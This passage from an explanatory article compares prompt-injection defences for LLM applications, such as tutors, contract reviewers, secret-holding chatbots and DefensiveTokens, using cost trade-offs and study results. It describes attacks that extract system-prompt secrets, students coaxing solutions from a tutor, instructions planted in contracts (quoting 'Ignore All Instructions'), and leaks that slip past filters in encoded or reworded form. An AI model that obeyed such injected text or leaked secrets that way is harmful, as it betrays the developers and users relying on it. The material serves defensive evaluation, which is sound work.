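If having a person review a passage costs the payments agent's owner $2, the agent should keep passages with less than a 0.2% chance of being an attack, drop those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest for review. A $2 review is never worthwhile for the translator, because keeping the passage costs at most $1.

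The range for review shrinks quickly if reviewers make mistakes. If they approve 10% of attacks, the payments agent should ask for review only between about 0.2% and 7%, and drop anything above that. A developer who assumes perfect reviewers would send people many passages that the agent should drop. Kumar and Sahaym did not test human review in their main experiments, so they do not show how well it works in practice.

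### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Plotting each defence's security against its utility shows the trade-off frontier. The developer can discard any defence that another beats on both measures, however they weigh the two. They then choose the remaining defence that gives the highest developer utility. Some defences on the frontier can never be chosen this way, as this invented example shows.

| Defence | Security | Utility | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
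|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The middle defence is on the frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both measures. But it is never the best choice for any value of λ, because its developer utility is always 0.70, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.725. On a graph, it lies below the straight line between the strict and lenient defences.

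A developer can set a minimum utility and then choose the most secure defence that meets it. A minimum of 0.65 rules out the strict defence and leaves the middle one as the most secure choice.

Whether the developer should choose the middle defence depends on how much harm each spoiled session does. If every spoiled session does the same harm, the weighted sum correctly rules out the middle defence. In theory, the developer could even assign each session at random to the strict or the lenient defence, for an average of 0.725 on both measures, but attackers could keep starting new sessions until they got the lenient one.

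A floor is more suitable when losses are not proportional to the number of failures. Customers might tolerate a chatbot that fails one time in five but abandon one that fails half the time. A floor also suits applications whose contracts promise a minimum level of service, and it can protect small groups of users whose losses hardly affect an average.

A hard security requirement makes sense when a single successful attack does irreversible damage, or when nobody can credibly estimate how much harm an exploit would do. For example, once somebody has published a secret key, stopping the next hundred attacks does not help. The developer then sets a minimum level of security and chooses the most useful defence that meets it. The requirement should apply to the best attacker or take the form of a guarantee. If the only defence that meets it is one that blocks everything, the application should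 not have access to the secret.

A small measurement error can reverse a choice based on floors and requirements. The middle defence's utility of 0.70, measured on 60 sessions, has a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.80, so its true utility might be below the floor of 0.65.

### A programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares defences for a tutor that should guide students through programming exercises without giving them the solutions. The attackers are students who want the full answer. The test had 480 synthetic questions in English and Portuguese, 369 of them attacks and 111 legitimate. The defences included Maiorano's own pipeline, which combines text patterns with checks on the structure of inputs and outputs; Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta; and NeMo Guardrails, which uses an LLM to vet each question.

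| Defence and setting | Attacks missed | Legitimate questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text patterns only | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.3% | 0.0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard, default | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.7% | 0.0% | about 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0.0% | about 1,670 ms |

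Maiorano favours the pipeline because it blocked no legitimate questions, and writes that Prompt Guard cannot match it at any threshold. The results in the table contradict this. With a higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked no legitimate questions and missed fewer attacks than the pipeline. The permissive version of NeMo Guardrails missed only 2.4% of attacks. The pipeline's advantages are speed and a low price. NeMo Guardrails cost $12.50 per 1,000 questions in its balanced setting. Whether a student would mind waiting another 1.7 seconds depends on how long the tutor already takes to answer.

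The break-even formula helps in choosing between the two NeMo settings. The balanced one stops another 2.4% of attacks but blocks 16.2% of legitimate questions. If a tenth of questions are attacks, the balanced setting is worthwhile only if a leaked solution does at least as much harm as 60 blocked questions, which seems unlikely for homework.

A defence that produces no false positives on 111 questions could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. Averages also hide differences between users. The balanced NeMo setting blocked 6 of the 21 legitimate questions written as if by a curious beginner, and the pipeline missed 73.5% of attacks in Portuguese compared with 25.1% in English.

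Maiorano then sent the 171 attacks that got past the pipeline to a tutor based on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no leaked solutions, although it may have missed subtle ones. The tutor may not have needed an input filter, but to find out, Maiorano would have had to send it all 369 attacks without one.

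### Contract review

Companies use LLMs to answer questions about contracts, such as whether a supplier guarantees a level of service. The other party writes the contract and may plant instructions for the LLM among its many legitimate commands. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tests eleven small classifiers on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. The three researchers work at Ivo AI, whose contract review system supplied the private contracts.

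A contract counted as flagged if a classifier flagged any of its chunks. The classifiers' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 92.4% on the private contracts and from 0% to 100% on the public ones. The classifier that never flagged a clean contract detected almost no attacks. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the best classifier detected 31.5% of attacks on the public contracts. Five simple text patterns detected 22.2% without flagging any clean public contract.

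LLMs told to look for such attacks did much better. The best value came from a two-stage cascade, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, checked every contract and Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those Haiku flagged. The cascade detected 90.0% of attacks with no false positives. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than using Haiku alone, and 6.5 times less than using Opus for every contract.

The second stage was especially helpful with harmless instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request to include the contract's date in every summary. Haiku flagged 80% of contracts containing this request, and the cascade flagged none. Requiring Haiku to be 95% confident was less effective, since it still flagged 65% of those contracts and its detection rate fell to 84.4%.

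A cascade is an "all" rule that stops early to save money. Opus checks only what Haiku flags, so the cascade misses any attack that Haiku misses. It also misses attacks that Haiku flags but Opus clears. The second kind of miss can matter for false claims that somebody has already settled the question under review, which Haiku detected more often than Opus did.

The cascade's false positive rate of 0% may be less certain than it looks. For Haiku alone, Heimann and colleagues report 1.67% on the private contracts and 5.00% on the public ones. These rates match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510, the sizes of the full collections. The LLM tests therefore probably used only the 60 contracts per collection in which the researchers planted attacks. If the cascade's rate also comes from 60 contracts, the true rate could be almost 5%.

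Heimann and colleagues tested a fixed set of attacks and did not measure delay. They recommend that a flag alert a lawyer rather than block the review. A false positive then takes a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

### Keeping a secret

An output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt seems an obvious choice for an application with secrets in that prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compares nine configurations, including one with no defence. An LLM wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, using the responses to improve the next ones. The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while an input filter broke after 39 rounds and the defences that relied on instructions to the model broke after 49 to 277.

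However, the test detected leaks in nearly the same way as the filter. It searched each reply for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the system prompt. Both would have missed a secret that the model revealed in an encoded or reworded form, as the researchers acknowledge. The result therefore shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but not that the secrets were safe.

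When the researchers combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. But the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30, so none of the 23 revealed a complete secret. The filter's measured advantage over this combination was in protecting the chatbot's name and instructions.

The study did not include legitimate users or attacks spread over several messages. The filter looks for any text from the system prompt, so it could also block ordinary replies that share a phrase with the prompt. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product several times.

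A developer can protect secrets by keeping them out of the prompt. If separate software holds a password and uses it when needed, the model cannot reveal it in any form, and legitimate users lose nothing. An output filter is a reasonable backup for secrets that must stay in the prompt.

### A defence with a switch

Many applications handle both trusted and untrusted text, so the best defence can differ from one request to the next. Retraining a model affects every request, but *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that developers can switch on and off.

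The model's provider adds five special tokens to the vocabulary and optimises the vectors that represent them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Half the training examples contain an attack, and the provider optimises the vectors so that the model still answers the user's request. A developer who wants protection puts the five tokens before the input. Without them, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

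Chen and colleagues tested the tokens on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On their largest benchmark, with over 31,000 examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) with the tokens was 0.24%, similar to retraining. The average answer-quality score was almost unchanged, at 29.7% with the tokens and 29.8% without. But the average ASR fell only from 95.2% to 48.8% against attacks optimised with full knowledge of the tokens. The method also protects only against indirect attacks.

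The main drawback for users is lost content. When the tokens were on, the share of SecFid's planted questions that models ignored rose by an average of 42 percentage points. A translation app should therefore usually leave the tokens off. An email assistant could switch them on when it reads messages from strangers and off when it edits the user's own draft. Ordinary software should control the switch, because an attacker could try to persuade the model to turn the tokens off. A payments agent would still need limits on its tools, because optimised attacks often succeeded.

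### Putting the steps in order

A developer who is choosing a defence can proceed as follows:

1. Collect sessions from real users and have people label a random sample to estimate the share of attackers. A detector's flags alone can be misleading. If it catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 3% of legitimate sessions and flags 3.5% of all sessions, about 0.6% are attacks. If its false positive rate is really 3.4%, only about 0.1% are.
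2. Choose measures that cover what these users could lose, such as refused questions for a tutor, missing sentences for a translator and unfinished tasks for an agent.
3. Decide on a weight, a floor or a security requirement before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever one favours a preferred defence.
4. Test each complete defence stack with the model and the order of defences planned for the finished application, because defences can interfere with each other.
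5. Have adaptive attackers try to break the best candidates, and recalculate the ranking with the new success rates.
6. Vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the choice changes.

To apply the last step to the shop chatbot, suppose the developer knows only that between 0.1% and 1% of sessions are attacks. An exploit still costs $500 and a spoiled session $2. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 sessions.

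| Rule | 0.1% attackers | 1% attackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block if any defence fires | $824 | $1,402 |
| Block only if all fire | $445 | $4,270 |

Neither rule is best across the whole range. Choosing "any" when attackers are rare wastes $379 per 1,000 sessions, while choosing "all" when they are common wastes $2,867, so "any" is the safer choice until the developer has a better estimate of how common attackers are. If attackers turn out to be rare, a better estimate would save up to $379 per 1,000 sessions, which the developer can compare with the cost of labelling more sessions.
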